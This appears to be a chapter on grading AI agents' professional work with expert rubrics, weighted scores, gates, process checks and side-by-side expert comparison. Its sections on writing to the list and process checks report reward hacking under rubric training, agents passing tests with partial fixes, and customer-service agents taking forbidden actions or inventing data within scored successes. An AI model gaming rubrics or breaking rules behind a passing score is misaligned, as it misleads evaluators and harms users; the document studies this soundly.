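Many benchmark builders start from work that someone has actually done. More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark in *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which covers 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. Experts upload projects that took them days or weeks, with the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a proposed way to grade it. The grader can then compare new attempts with the finished project. The team rejects tasks with no checkable target, such as "Design an RPG game with monsters",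 but would accept rebuilding a particular existing game with a named tool. As with OSWorld 2.0, this makes grading more reliable but leaves out some of the most open-ended work.

Criteria can also come from a finished deliverable. *FinProBench* (2026) derives rubrics of 38 to 49 criteria from professionals' documents for 20 financial tasks. The expert has to separate what any good document would contain from what its author happened to do. Otherwise the rubric will reject sound alternatives, as the Pylint tests did when they required a function with one particular name.

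A user's request may mislead a rubric writer who takes it literally. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) describes a user who asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the request for help would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary. Rubric writers at Surge AI therefore read several AI answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why before writing criteria.

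In *RubricBench*, by contrast, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had annotators write criteria without seeing any answers, so that no answer could influence the standard. Seeing answers first can shape the criteria, as it did in Szymanski and colleagues' study, but someone who has seen none may not foresee the mistakes they will contain. An expert can get most of the benefits of both methods by listing the requirements first and adding to the list after reading some answers.

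### Making the criteria observable

"Gives good tax advice" is a poor criterion because two graders could apply it very differently. They are much less likely to disagree about a criterion that names Anna's deadline. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, experts write the expected facts, units, dates and tolerances into the criteria so that the grader doesn't have to search the web. For recommendations, the criteria cover how well the report compares the options and respects the user's constraints, so more than one choice can be acceptable. *LH-Bench* (2026) also ties its criteria to events that a grader can see in the agent's log or files.

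The usual advice is that each criterion should test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues warn against dividing criteria too finely. Suppose an expert split the deadline into three criteria: the memo mentions a deadline, gives the right month and gives the right year. A memo that told Anna she had until October 2027 would meet two of the three, yet she could lose the whole exclusion by following it. Mehta and colleagues therefore aim for the smallest unit that still means something by itself, which here is the complete date.

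Criteria need to be worded with the same care. One of Surge AI's criteria required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the AI grader flagged "his heart". The criterion's author fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words.

Adding explanation to a rubric's criteria doesn't always improve grading. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two changes to criteria that people had written for long research reports. Adding a few short examples to each criterion slightly improved agreement between model graders and people. When a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifications and examples, agreement on one system's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that the expansion shifted the criteria's meaning and emphasis.

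### Weights and penalties

Most rubrics turn the grader's decisions into a score with a formula like this:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met − penalties) / (sum of all positive weights)

Here is an invented rubric for the memo that applied the tax rule correctly but left out Anna's deadline.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule correctly to both dates | 4 | Yes | 4 |
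| Warns about the August 2027 deadline | 5 | No | 0 |
| Calculates the tax correctly | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains the answer clearly | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Total | 13 | | 8 |

The score is 8/13, or about 62%. If the memo also told Anna that she could safely wait until 2028, and the rubric deducted 4 points for that mistake, the score would drop to (8 − 4)/13, or about 31%.

The expert's view of the deadline matters more here than anything the grader does. In the next table, the memo and the grader's four decisions stay the same, and only the rubric's treatment of the missing warning changes.

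| Treatment of the warning | Score | Verdict with a pass mark of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 8/9, or 89% | Pass |
| Weight 5 | 8/13, or 62% | Pass |
| Weight 6 | 8/14, or 57% | Fail |
| Gate | 0 | Fail |

Few experts could defend giving a criterion a weight of 6 rather than 5, yet that choice can decide whether a memo passes. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for testing agents on professional work, therefore says that evaluators who report weighted scores must state where the weights came from.

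Some weights are plainly wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives two rubrics for a memo on whether to freeze a project for outside review. The good one assigns 5 points to the right recommendation, 3 to a key measurement and 1 to the correct filename. The bad one assigns 5 points each to the filename, the measurement and clear headings, and 1 to the recommendation. A memo that gets everything right except the recommendation would score 4/9, or 44%, on the good rubric and 15/16, or 94%, on the bad one.

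Sharma and colleagues give each criterion a weight from −5 to +5, with negative weights for faults such as false statements and irrelevant material. They call a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5 in either direction, and optional otherwise. A partly satisfied criterion counts for half its weight. The formula adds mandatory and optional criteria together, so a report that misses a mandatory criterion can make up the lost points by meeting several optional ones. The researchers point out that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or sound work that lacks polish. Reporting separate scores for mandatory and optional criteria would distinguish the two cases.

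Mehta and colleagues' formula also has bonus criteria, which raise the score when the work meets them but don't lower it otherwise. An adviser might earn a bonus for telling Anna which records to keep. The formula's penalties deduct points for a fault but don't add points for avoiding it. Some other formulas give points for avoiding faults, so a nearly empty memo can score fairly well just because it contains few of them.

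### Gates

A gate stops other criteria from making up for a fatal fault. Sun and colleagues call their most common scoring method "gate-and-score". In a machining task, for example, the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise, a program measures how closely the surface matches the design and scores its quality.

Work that clears the gate can earn partial credit, so average scores are well above the share of tasks that agents complete fully. In June 2026, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, got full marks on 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks, with an average score of 64.7%. On the hardest group, it got full marks on none and averaged 11.2%. The average is useful for tracking progress on hard tasks, but a client would need to know what was missing from the unfinished work.

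A faulty gate does more damage than any other faulty criterion because one mistake wipes out the whole score. Before a task enters the benchmark, a committee of experts checks the reference answer and confirms that the passing limits are neither impossibly narrow nor too loose. Using few gates also makes sense, because if Wei and colleagues turned every criterion they label "critical" into a gate, most of the problems of all-or-nothing scoring would return.

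Experts may disagree about what should be a gate. An adviser who thinks the memo had to raise problems Anna hadn't asked about could make the deadline a gate, while one who thinks it only had to answer her question could give the deadline a low weight.

### Trying the rubric on good and bad work

Before using a criterion, Surge AI's authors grade a reference answer by hand and check that the model grader agrees. They then edit the answer to change the correct verdict and check that the grader's verdict changes too. For the deadline criterion, an author would delete the warning from a good memo. Shi and colleagues tested their checking programs in much the same way.

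This procedure tests only the criteria that already exist. If nobody had thought of the deadline, every criterion could work perfectly and the memo without the warning would still score 100%. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) look for such gaps by having an AI model write an answer that meets every criterion. A second model, which sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists what is still missing, and its useful findings become new criteria. In a similar step, a model writes deliberately bad answers, and the faults the reviewer finds are used to identify those the rubric overlooks. Together, the two steps raised the correlation between the resulting rankings of answers and those from expert rubrics only from 0.36 to 0.40. They also can't add Anna's deadline to the rubric unless the reviewing model identifies it as missing.

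Tkachenko and colleagues also delete any criterion that a weak model's answers meet more often than a strong model's. This is a sensible way to find criteria that reward the wrong thing, but it could remove a good criterion that the strong model tends to miss. Astra, for example, never mentioned Anna's deadline. If Astra had been the strong model and a weaker one had sometimes mentioned the deadline, the procedure would have deleted the deadline criterion, which was the most important in the case.

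*LifeSearch* checks tasks with very low scores for flaws in the rubric and corrects them. It also tightens the criteria of tasks that turn out to be too easy, which helps to separate strong models but may push the standard above what a client would need.

Sharma and colleagues' benchmark of 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per question and a little over an hour per criterion. One person drafted each question and its rubric, a second sent them back with comments until both people were satisfied, and a third reviewed them independently. The best of three commercial research systems met 67.7% of the criteria by weight in 2025. The researchers call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering and skill in designing tasks, who worked on subjects they were familiar with. The benchmark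 therefore doesn't show what a specialist in each subject would add.

### Evidence that expert rubrics measure and teach the right things

Mehta and colleagues argue that expert rubrics measure instruction-following better than tests that programs can score. An older test, IFEval, uses constraints that a program can check, such as word counts and forbidden characters, so a model can pass by writing nonsense without commas or the letter "c". Their new benchmark has 75 requests and 1,559 criteria, some of which cover unstated needs or conditions that apply only in some cases. The 18 models tested met every criterion on between 0% and 40.4% of requests.

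The argument about coverage is convincing, but the spread of scores is weaker evidence. A test can produce a wide range of scores without ranking models by the quality of their work. Comparing the rubric scores with experts' overall verdicts on the same answers would give more direct evidence.

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 requests and rewarded each answer according to the share of rubric criteria it met. On requests held back from training, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a model about 60 times as large without this training. Success also rose on two tests by other groups, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%, which suggests that the model learned more than how to satisfy one company's rubrics. However, both outside tests also use rubrics, so they might miss the same problems.

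A separate experiment provides stronger evidence on this point. Training a larger model, GLM 4.6, with expert rubrics in a simulated company raised its success rate on unfamiliar tasks there from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also raised the model's success rate on Toolathlon, an outside test of long tasks with software tools, from 18.8% to 25.6%.

These gains show that expert rubrics can work as a reward, but not how much the expertise contributed, because neither experiment also trained the same model on rubrics written by laypeople or AI models. The Qwen result comes from a single training run in which every criterion was required, so it didn't test bonuses or penalties. Surge AI also sells the kind of data that the paper recommends.

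### Rubrics by people and rubrics by models

If AI models could write equally good rubrics, most of those hours would be unnecessary. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written rubrics with rubrics based on human feedback, using research-paper abstracts and charts. People worked with an agent over several rounds, sending messages, editing its files and correcting its criteria, and a language model turned what they did into a rubric. The researchers then scored the agent's first, unaided drafts.

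| Task | Score on rubrics by a model alone | Score on human-informed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 98.3% | 82.3% |
| Charts | 88.7% | 66.4% |

Computer science PhD students from five universities judged the abstracts. They were in at least their second year and had experience of academic writing, so they could fairly be called experts in writing abstracts. People from a recruitment network, who had worked with data in fields such as healthcare, business and engineering, judged the charts. The researchers describe this second group as general workers when they explain why the rubrics it wrote without a model's help missed more faults.

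The gap probably overstates how much the model-written rubrics missed. The human-informed criteria came from people's corrections to the same drafts that the researchers scored, so those drafts were bound to lose points. About 30% of the criteria also reflected one person's preferences, such as for numbered points. Still, a score of 98.3% seems too high for drafts that people then spent several rounds improving.

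Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by changing the rubric while keeping the judging model the same. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer in 58.0% of pairs with rubrics it had written itself and in 85.3% with human rubrics. Guessing would be right in about 50%. Six other models gained between 22 and 28 percentage points from using the human rubrics. Two people worked independently on each human rubric, and a senior reviewer combined their versions.

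One request in the set reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human-written rubric required an answer to point out that the rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric tested the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3%. Testing the arithmetic would have been reasonable if the request had given a rate.

The size of the difference depends partly on which pairs were chosen. Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult cases, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The model-written rubrics would probably do better on ordinary pairs. Overall, all seven models did slightly or much better with their own rubrics than with no rubric. These figures don't support the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), which uses the results to argue that a poor rubric can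 be worse than none.

Newer methods have narrowed the gap only a little. Tkachenko and colleagues ranked the same eight answers to each task twice, once using rubrics from their procedure and once using rubrics from experts. The average rank correlation was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This was the best result of the six methods they tested, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the rankings from two experts' rubrics would agree. The researchers also excluded one benchmark's chemistry tasks because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision.

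*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that rubrics from its own automated method won 70% of their pairwise matches, while human-written ones won 28%. In *WorkBorne*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 7,882 computer tasks without human authors. An AI model wrote a rubric of about ten criteria for each task and used the rubrics to select good examples for training. A model trained on those examples completed 61.8% of an outside test, up from 43.1%. A few bad examples among thousands may do little harm in training.

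Having a model draft the rubric saves much of the writing time, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve the draft. Sharma and colleagues had people write every criterion from scratch because they worried that reviewers would anchor on a model's draft. Neither group tested the two approaches against each other. Anchoring seems most serious for criteria that the draft omits. An expert can reduce this risk if, before opening the draft, she writes down the few faults that would make the work unusable.

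### Writing to the list

A memo could meet all four criteria for Anna's case and still be poor, for example if the warning appears on page nine, after a history of property tax. Critics of rubrics object that a list of criteria can miss the overall quality of a piece of work, and that people who know the list can tailor their work to earn points.

Training experiments support this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer medical questions, with a weighted rubric as its reward. Its score on detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria, which clinicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers also became four times as long. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians'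 criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor must not be buried in text.

Much of this is due to the weighted sum. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. When the researchers edited answers by hand, naming one more concrete item raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

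*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that a more accurate grader doesn't solve reward hacking. Strong AI models compared answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric, but the untrained one when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

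Neither study shows that expert-written rubrics fail to the same degree. Both trained their medical models on RubricHub, a collection that combines criteria from several AI models. In the first study, scoring answers with criteria written by clinicians also revealed the damage, so a list of criteria can capture at least part of what makes an answer good as a whole. Mehta and colleagues saw no such decline after training on expert rubrics, but they checked by reading a sample of answers, which is weaker than a blind comparison.

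One remedy is to group criteria that belong together and give points only when the work meets every criterion in the group. In Anna's case, an expert could group the tax rule with the deadline, since knowing one without the other may mislead her. The memo would then lose all 9 points for that group and score 4/13, or 31%, instead of 62%. In the medical study, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the clinicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and kept the gains on the detailed ones. The untrained model still scored much higher on the clinicians' criteria, at 54.1.

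Other remedies change the training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed list. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) combines rubric scores with judgments of which answer is better overall, to account for qualities that the criteria don't cover.

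The danger is smaller but remains when the agent being graded has never seen the rubric. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports from two of the three systems tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Length would account for only 6% to 8% of the variation in scores, and some of that is fair because a longer report can contain more of what the reader needs. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), AI essays beat students' essays by 18.35 points in total on a Korean writing rubric, but the paper warns that such a lead can come from a narrow set of formal criteria.

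An expert can check whether a rubric is missing a criterion by reading a few high-scoring pieces of work without the rubric and deciding whether she would send them to a client. If she would hold back a memo that scored 95%, her reason may be the missing criterion.

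## Checking the steps as well as the result

A finished memo may not show how its author reached the answer. Suppose the furniture maker earns 440,000 euros in a normal year and the right discount rate is 10%, so the company is worth 4.4 million. An analyst who wrongly treats the insurance payout as yearly income might put earnings at 550,000. If she also uses a discount rate that is too high, 12.5%, she gets 550,000 / 0.125, or 4.4 million again. A grader who checks only the final figure will pass her work. If somebody later corrects the rate but not the income, the value rises to 5.5 million.

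A process check could catch both mistakes. It takes more work, because someone has to read the drafts or the log. It also needs a standard for how the work should proceed as well as for how it should end.

### Right results by a bad route

*GroundEval* (2026) cites an earlier study of mathematical reasoning, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which showed that rewarding a model only for its final answers can reward wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *GroundEval* also warns that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it got its answer, so a process check is safer if it relies on the agent's actions.

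Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked for lucky successes among 1,136 runs in which agents passed the tests on programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They compared the steps in each run with those in other successful runs of the same task, and classed 122 runs (10.7%) as "lucky passes". In 42 of these, the agent reached a working fix by repeated, poorly planned attempts. In another 41, it made only part of the fix and passed because the tests didn't cover the rest.

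These two groups should be judged differently. A partial fix is a false pass, which better tests or a maintainer's review could also catch. A client has little reason to reject a complete fix because the agent found it by trial and error. A developer might still leave that run out of the training data, since the same habit would be dangerous where the agent can't undo its actions.

Agents sometimes reach the right result through steps that do harm. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents that handle customer requests for an airline and a retailer under a written policy. An AI judge reviewed the conversations that the benchmark had scored as successes, looking for forbidden actions, false statements about the policy, invented data, broken promises, and customers' wishes or questions that the agent had ignored. Depending on the model and the business, it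 found at least one such fault in 27% to 78% of the successes. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 had a success rate of 68% and Kimi K2 Thinking 61%, but when only faultless successes counted, Kimi led by 27% to 16%. The researchers then read all 131 airline successes in which the judge had found faults and confirmed about 94% of its findings.

The share of faulty successes depends on which rules count. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 customer-service runs with perfect scores broke at least one procedural rule. One common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which may not affect the customer at all, whereas wrongly telling her that her ticket is non-refundable could cost her the fare. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying and can't detect breaches of experts' unwritten norms.

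A gate is a better fit for a few serious prohibitions. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, score each run as

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

where robustness measures whether the agent recovers when a tool fails, and α and β add up to 1. Safety drops to zero if the agent takes a forbidden action, and the whole score drops with it. A program detects these actions by comparing the agent's tool calls and the server logs with 125 rules.

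The researchers also tried replacing the program with an AI judge. They gave it the full transcript and the grading code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program had caught. Adding the server logs didn't help. The judge had the evidence but didn't apply the rules reliably, and it sometimes justified what the agent had done. A program should therefore check any prohibition that an expert can state exactly.

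### A workflow that doubles as a rubric

*LH-Bench* uses one expert document both to guide the agent and to grade it. In its main set of tasks, agents build working websites from 33 designs made in Figma, a design tool. Four experienced front-end engineers wrote the workflow, which tells the agent what to do at each stage and which mistakes to avoid. They also wrote the rubrics that graders use to judge whether the agent followed it.

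One checkpoint is "token file created before components". Tokens are named values for colours, fonts and spacing, and components are the reusable parts of a page, such as buttons. If a website defines its brand's blue once, a programmer can change it everywhere with one edit. An agent that builds the buttons first may copy the colour's code into each of them. A grader can see in the log whether the agent created the token file before the components.

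The rubric includes such events in a five-point scale. To earn a 3 for tokens, the agent must create a file that covers at least four of six style categories and use it in the code. To earn a 4, it must also create the file before the components, give the tokens meaningful names and leave no stray fixed values in the code.

Separate AI judges score the agent's planning and recovery from errors, its adherence to the workflow, and the finished pages, which one judge compares with the original design. The separate scores help locate a weakness. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 3.73 out of 5 for its finished pages, which gives a developer little idea of what to improve. Its workflow scores were the lowest of the three agents compared for extracting tokens (1.66) and the highest for testing the build (3.45).

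The main result is that three AI models from different companies agreed more when they scored the same 92 runs with the engineers' criteria than with criteria written by a language model (average kappa of 0.60 versus 0.46). However, the engineers' list was also shorter, with four criteria instead of eight, and it used observable events instead of vague labels such as "Expert". The shorter list and clearer wording may have contributed as much to the improvement as the engineers' knowledge did.

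The AI judges agreed far less with a human expert. On individual runs, kappa was only 0.08 for the finished work and 0.06 for the workflow scores. The low agreement on workflow is less worrying, because the expert compared the websites themselves and an agent can build a good website in an untidy way. The low agreement on finished work is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to use the judges to assess a single website.

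Checks during the work can also help the agent correct itself. For example, if a preview of the website is blank, an automatic check can return a diagnosis and the next action to take. Across 96 runs, agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors (70.3%). They fixed 30 of 33 syntax errors, which usually produce precise error messages, but only one of six configuration errors.

The paper concludes that better feedback leads to better recovery. That is plausible, but configuration errors may also be harder to fix. In addition, OpenAI's Codex received only raw output after its previews, with no automatic checks, yet it recovered from 74% of its errors, more than either of the two agents that had automatic checks.

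Because the agents read the workflow before they start, the process score partly measures how well they follow instructions. This is fairer than grading them on hidden requirements, but the score doesn't show that the workflow produces better websites. In a small test without the workflow, only two of seven runs produced a website that could go online, compared with 78 of 96 in the main experiment. Those seven runs covered three tasks, so the comparison is rough.

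The work in *LH-Bench* is also limited to websites and to teaching videos, animations and presentations that agents produce by writing code. One of its two authors works at Metaphi, a company in this business that also publishes the benchmark's data.

### Partial credit

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports both an average and an all-or-nothing score for 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. Each task has about six criteria, and an AI judge uses the agent's actions and screenshots to decide each one separately. The table gives results for two models that newer ones have since replaced.

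| Model and tasks | Average share of criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 tasks | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 109 hard tasks | 53.2% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4, all 200 tasks | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4, 109 hard tasks | 33.8% | 3.7% |

On the hard tasks, Opus met about half the criteria but completed only 12 tasks. An agent that does half of every task averages 50%, and so does one that completes half the tasks and fails the rest entirely, so the average can't show how many tasks an agent finishes. As in *Agents' Last Exam*, the average is more useful for tracking progress, and the last column is more useful for a client who needs finished work.

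Partial credit also depends on how finely the criteria divide the work. One task asks for a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, and one criterion requires an itinerary with a game at every stadium. An agent that found games for only 20 stadiums would earn nothing for that criterion. Both models often got stuck on the first stage of such tasks, collecting the schedules, and scored zero.

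Judging each criterion separately also seems to make AI graders more accurate. On 120 runs by Opus, an AI judge that did this agreed with people at a kappa of 0.79 on single criteria and 0.85 on the resulting all-or-nothing verdicts. A different AI judge that gave one overall verdict per run reached only 0.51. The comparison gives the first method an advantage, though, because the people also judged the runs criterion by criterion.

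Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. Its example is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but fails to process the refund, which it describes as meaningfully better than an agent that fails immediately. That is true for the developer, who has less left to fix, but the customer gets no refund from either agent. Partial work is more useful to a client when someone else can finish it. If the furniture maker's analyst fell ill on the third day, her colleague could use the accounts she had carefully cleaned.

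A single early mistake can distort the partial score. An agent that picks the wrong product may also fail the criteria for colour, size and price, losing points four times for one error. To avoid this, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier designed not to penalise later steps for an earlier failure. The verifier also gives full process credit to an agent that did everything right until it was stopped by a login page it had no password for.

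Such an agent still fails on the outcome, which the verifier scores separately based on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. By the verifier's scoring, an agent running GPT-5 worked well enough in 63.5% of runs on one set of web tasks but achieved the user's goal in only 39.9%. A single score would either penalize the agent for obstacles it couldn't control or credit it with purchases it never made.

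### Routes the expert did not foresee

The main objection to process checks is that an agent may do good work in a way the expert never thought of. Anthropic says evaluators often want to check that an agent made particular tool calls in the right order, but it has found this too rigid because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers missed. It usually prefers to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tools for complex tasks.

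Comparing a run with several good solutions reduces the problem. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises evaluators for relying on a single reference path, and Sahoo and colleagues merge at least five successful runs into a map of known routes. Still, by their own classification, 15 of the 122 lucky passes were valid alternative approaches. If a client had rejected every lucky pass, about one rejection in eight would have been wrong for that reason alone. Adding more runs to the map can cover more valid approaches, but it can also introduce bad habits, because runs only have to pass the tests to be included.

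People also find the process harder to judge than the outcome. Rosset and colleagues had two or more annotators review each of 106 web runs, and agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.53 to 0.57 on the outcome and 0.36 to 0.45 on the process. According to the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026), researchers who study command-line agents have no shared standard for scoring process.

The objection is strong against a prescribed order of steps but weaker against a short list of things the agent must or must never do. Anthropic's own example of a grader for refunds contains such a list, which requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than $100 and send a confirmation. No sensible company would accept an unforeseen route that skipped the identity check, even if the refund happened to reach the right person.

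Whether a route is valid can also depend on whose interests count. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked the attempt as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user, but the airline might have agreed with the failing mark.

### When the procedure is part of the result

In an audit, an accountant examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors in the United States, can find an audit deficient even if the accounts are right. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) quotes the board's definition of the most serious findings, which depends on whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion when issuing it. PCAOB's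 *Basics of Inspections* explains that most deficiencies don't necessarily mean the accounts are materially wrong. Only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*. The center represents the auditing profession, so it has an interest in making deficiencies look harmless.

The audit procedure matters even though few companies restate their accounts. Suppose 98 of every 100 companies have sound accounts. An auditor who approved all 100 without opening a file would be right 98% of the time, but her opinions would be worthless because they couldn't help anyone find the other two. Investors pay for the evidence behind an opinion, and they can't tell from the opinion alone whether the auditor collected any.

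Some steps in a clinical protocol work the same way. Most patients aren't allergic to penicillin, so a nurse who gives it without asking about allergies will usually do no harm, and a patient's recovery is poor evidence that she followed the protocol. Other steps allow exceptions. A doctor may have good reason to lower the standard dose for a patient with weak kidneys, and a grader who failed every departure from the protocol would reject good care. Someone who knows the field has to mark which steps are fixed.

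For a website, the order of work matters much less. The token file is useful because it makes the code easier to change, and a reviewer can check in the finished code whether the components use it. If they do, the client loses nothing when an agent writes the buttons first and tidies up afterwards. The order can still help a developer understand why another website came out badly.

The furniture maker's valuation has steps of both sorts. The investor doesn't need to know whether her analyst read the lease before the accounts. But she does need to know that the analyst traced each large receipt to a contract, an invoice or an insurer's letter, because a total of 440,000 euros looks the same whether or not anyone checked it. A short list of required evidence would cover this and let the analyst decide how to organize the work.

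## Side-by-side comparison by experts, and what their disagreement means

An expert can often tell which of two valuations is better without first listing criteria, and side-by-side comparison relies on this ability. It suits work with many acceptable results, because the expert can weigh qualities that nobody thought to put in a rubric and doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 out of 5 means. But two experts comparing the same pair often disagree.

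### How GDPval compares two deliverables

The best-known example is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. People with an average of 14 years' experience in their occupation based each task on their own work and supplied a finished deliverable for it. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts grade AI models on them.

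Graders work in the occupation that the task comes from. Each grader receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, at least one from a model and one from a human expert, and ranks them. The ranking shows whether the model's deliverable was better than the human's, as good, or worse. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. This required 1,980 comparisons per model, which took over an hour each on average, or about a year's work for one person in total.

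Graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they judged a given task, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional took to do it.

Removing the labels didn't fully hide which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model's habits could have favoured or penalised that model without meaning to.

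### What 71% agreement means

Two graders of the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, by a measure that gives credit for near misses. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if she prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with scores H₁ and H₂,

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If two graders both prefer the model, their agreement is 1. If one prefers the model and the other calls a tie, it is 0.5, and if they prefer different deliverables, it is 0. When one grader prefers the model, another calls a tie and a third prefers the human, the three pairs score 0.5, 0 and 0.5, an average of one third. The researchers average over the pairs of graders for each deliverable, then over all deliverables.

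The same 71% could therefore mean that, in 100 pairs of verdicts, the graders picked opposite winners 29 times, or that one called a tie and the other picked a winner 58 times. A client would worry much more about the first case.

The 71% figure also includes agreement by chance. Suppose graders prefer the model in 40% of cases and the human in 50%, and call the other 10% ties. Two graders who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would score 51% on this measure. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does would turn 71% into (0.71 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.41. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa less suitable because their verdicts have an order, but weighted kappa, which Huang and colleagues used for *EverydayBench*, is designed for ordered verdicts.

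Vague instructions probably explain little of the disagreement. Experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as those in real work.

This much disagreement matters less when results are averaged over 220 tasks than when a client has one deliverable and one grader. It may also have grown since 2025. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's. Newer models have replaced all those in the paper, and graders may agree less often about their work if it is closer to professional quality.

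### What a win rate leaves open

The better of two deliverables can still be wrong. If two analysts both count the furniture maker's insurance payout as income that recurs every year, a grader may prefer the one with the clearer memo, but the investor will overpay whichever valuation she uses. A tie can mean two good valuations or two bad ones. A model that always ties with an excellent professional has the same record as a model that always ties with a careless one.

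A model's score also depends on whether ties are counted with wins. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses would score 40% on the first measure and 60% on the second.

Work that loses a side-by-side comparison can still be acceptable. Patwardhan and colleagues took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and asked other experts how bad they were. The most common rating, given nearly half the time, was that the work was acceptable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers dangerous errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, the new expert thought the model's work was better. The researchers don't report a similar check on the deliverables that won, so it isn't clear how many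 of those were unfit for use.

The choice between "better than the human's" and "good enough to use" has a large effect on how much time a model saves. The paper estimates this for a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the task herself if it isn't better than human work:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the win rate and H the time the professional needs for the task. For GPT-5, the formula gives about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. Suppose she instead accepted every usable deliverable, counting as usable all the winners and the 71% of losers that experts rated as acceptable or better. She would then redo about 18% of the tasks, and the expected time would be about 185 minutes, less than half of the 404 she needs without the model. The researchers point out that such estimates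 leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

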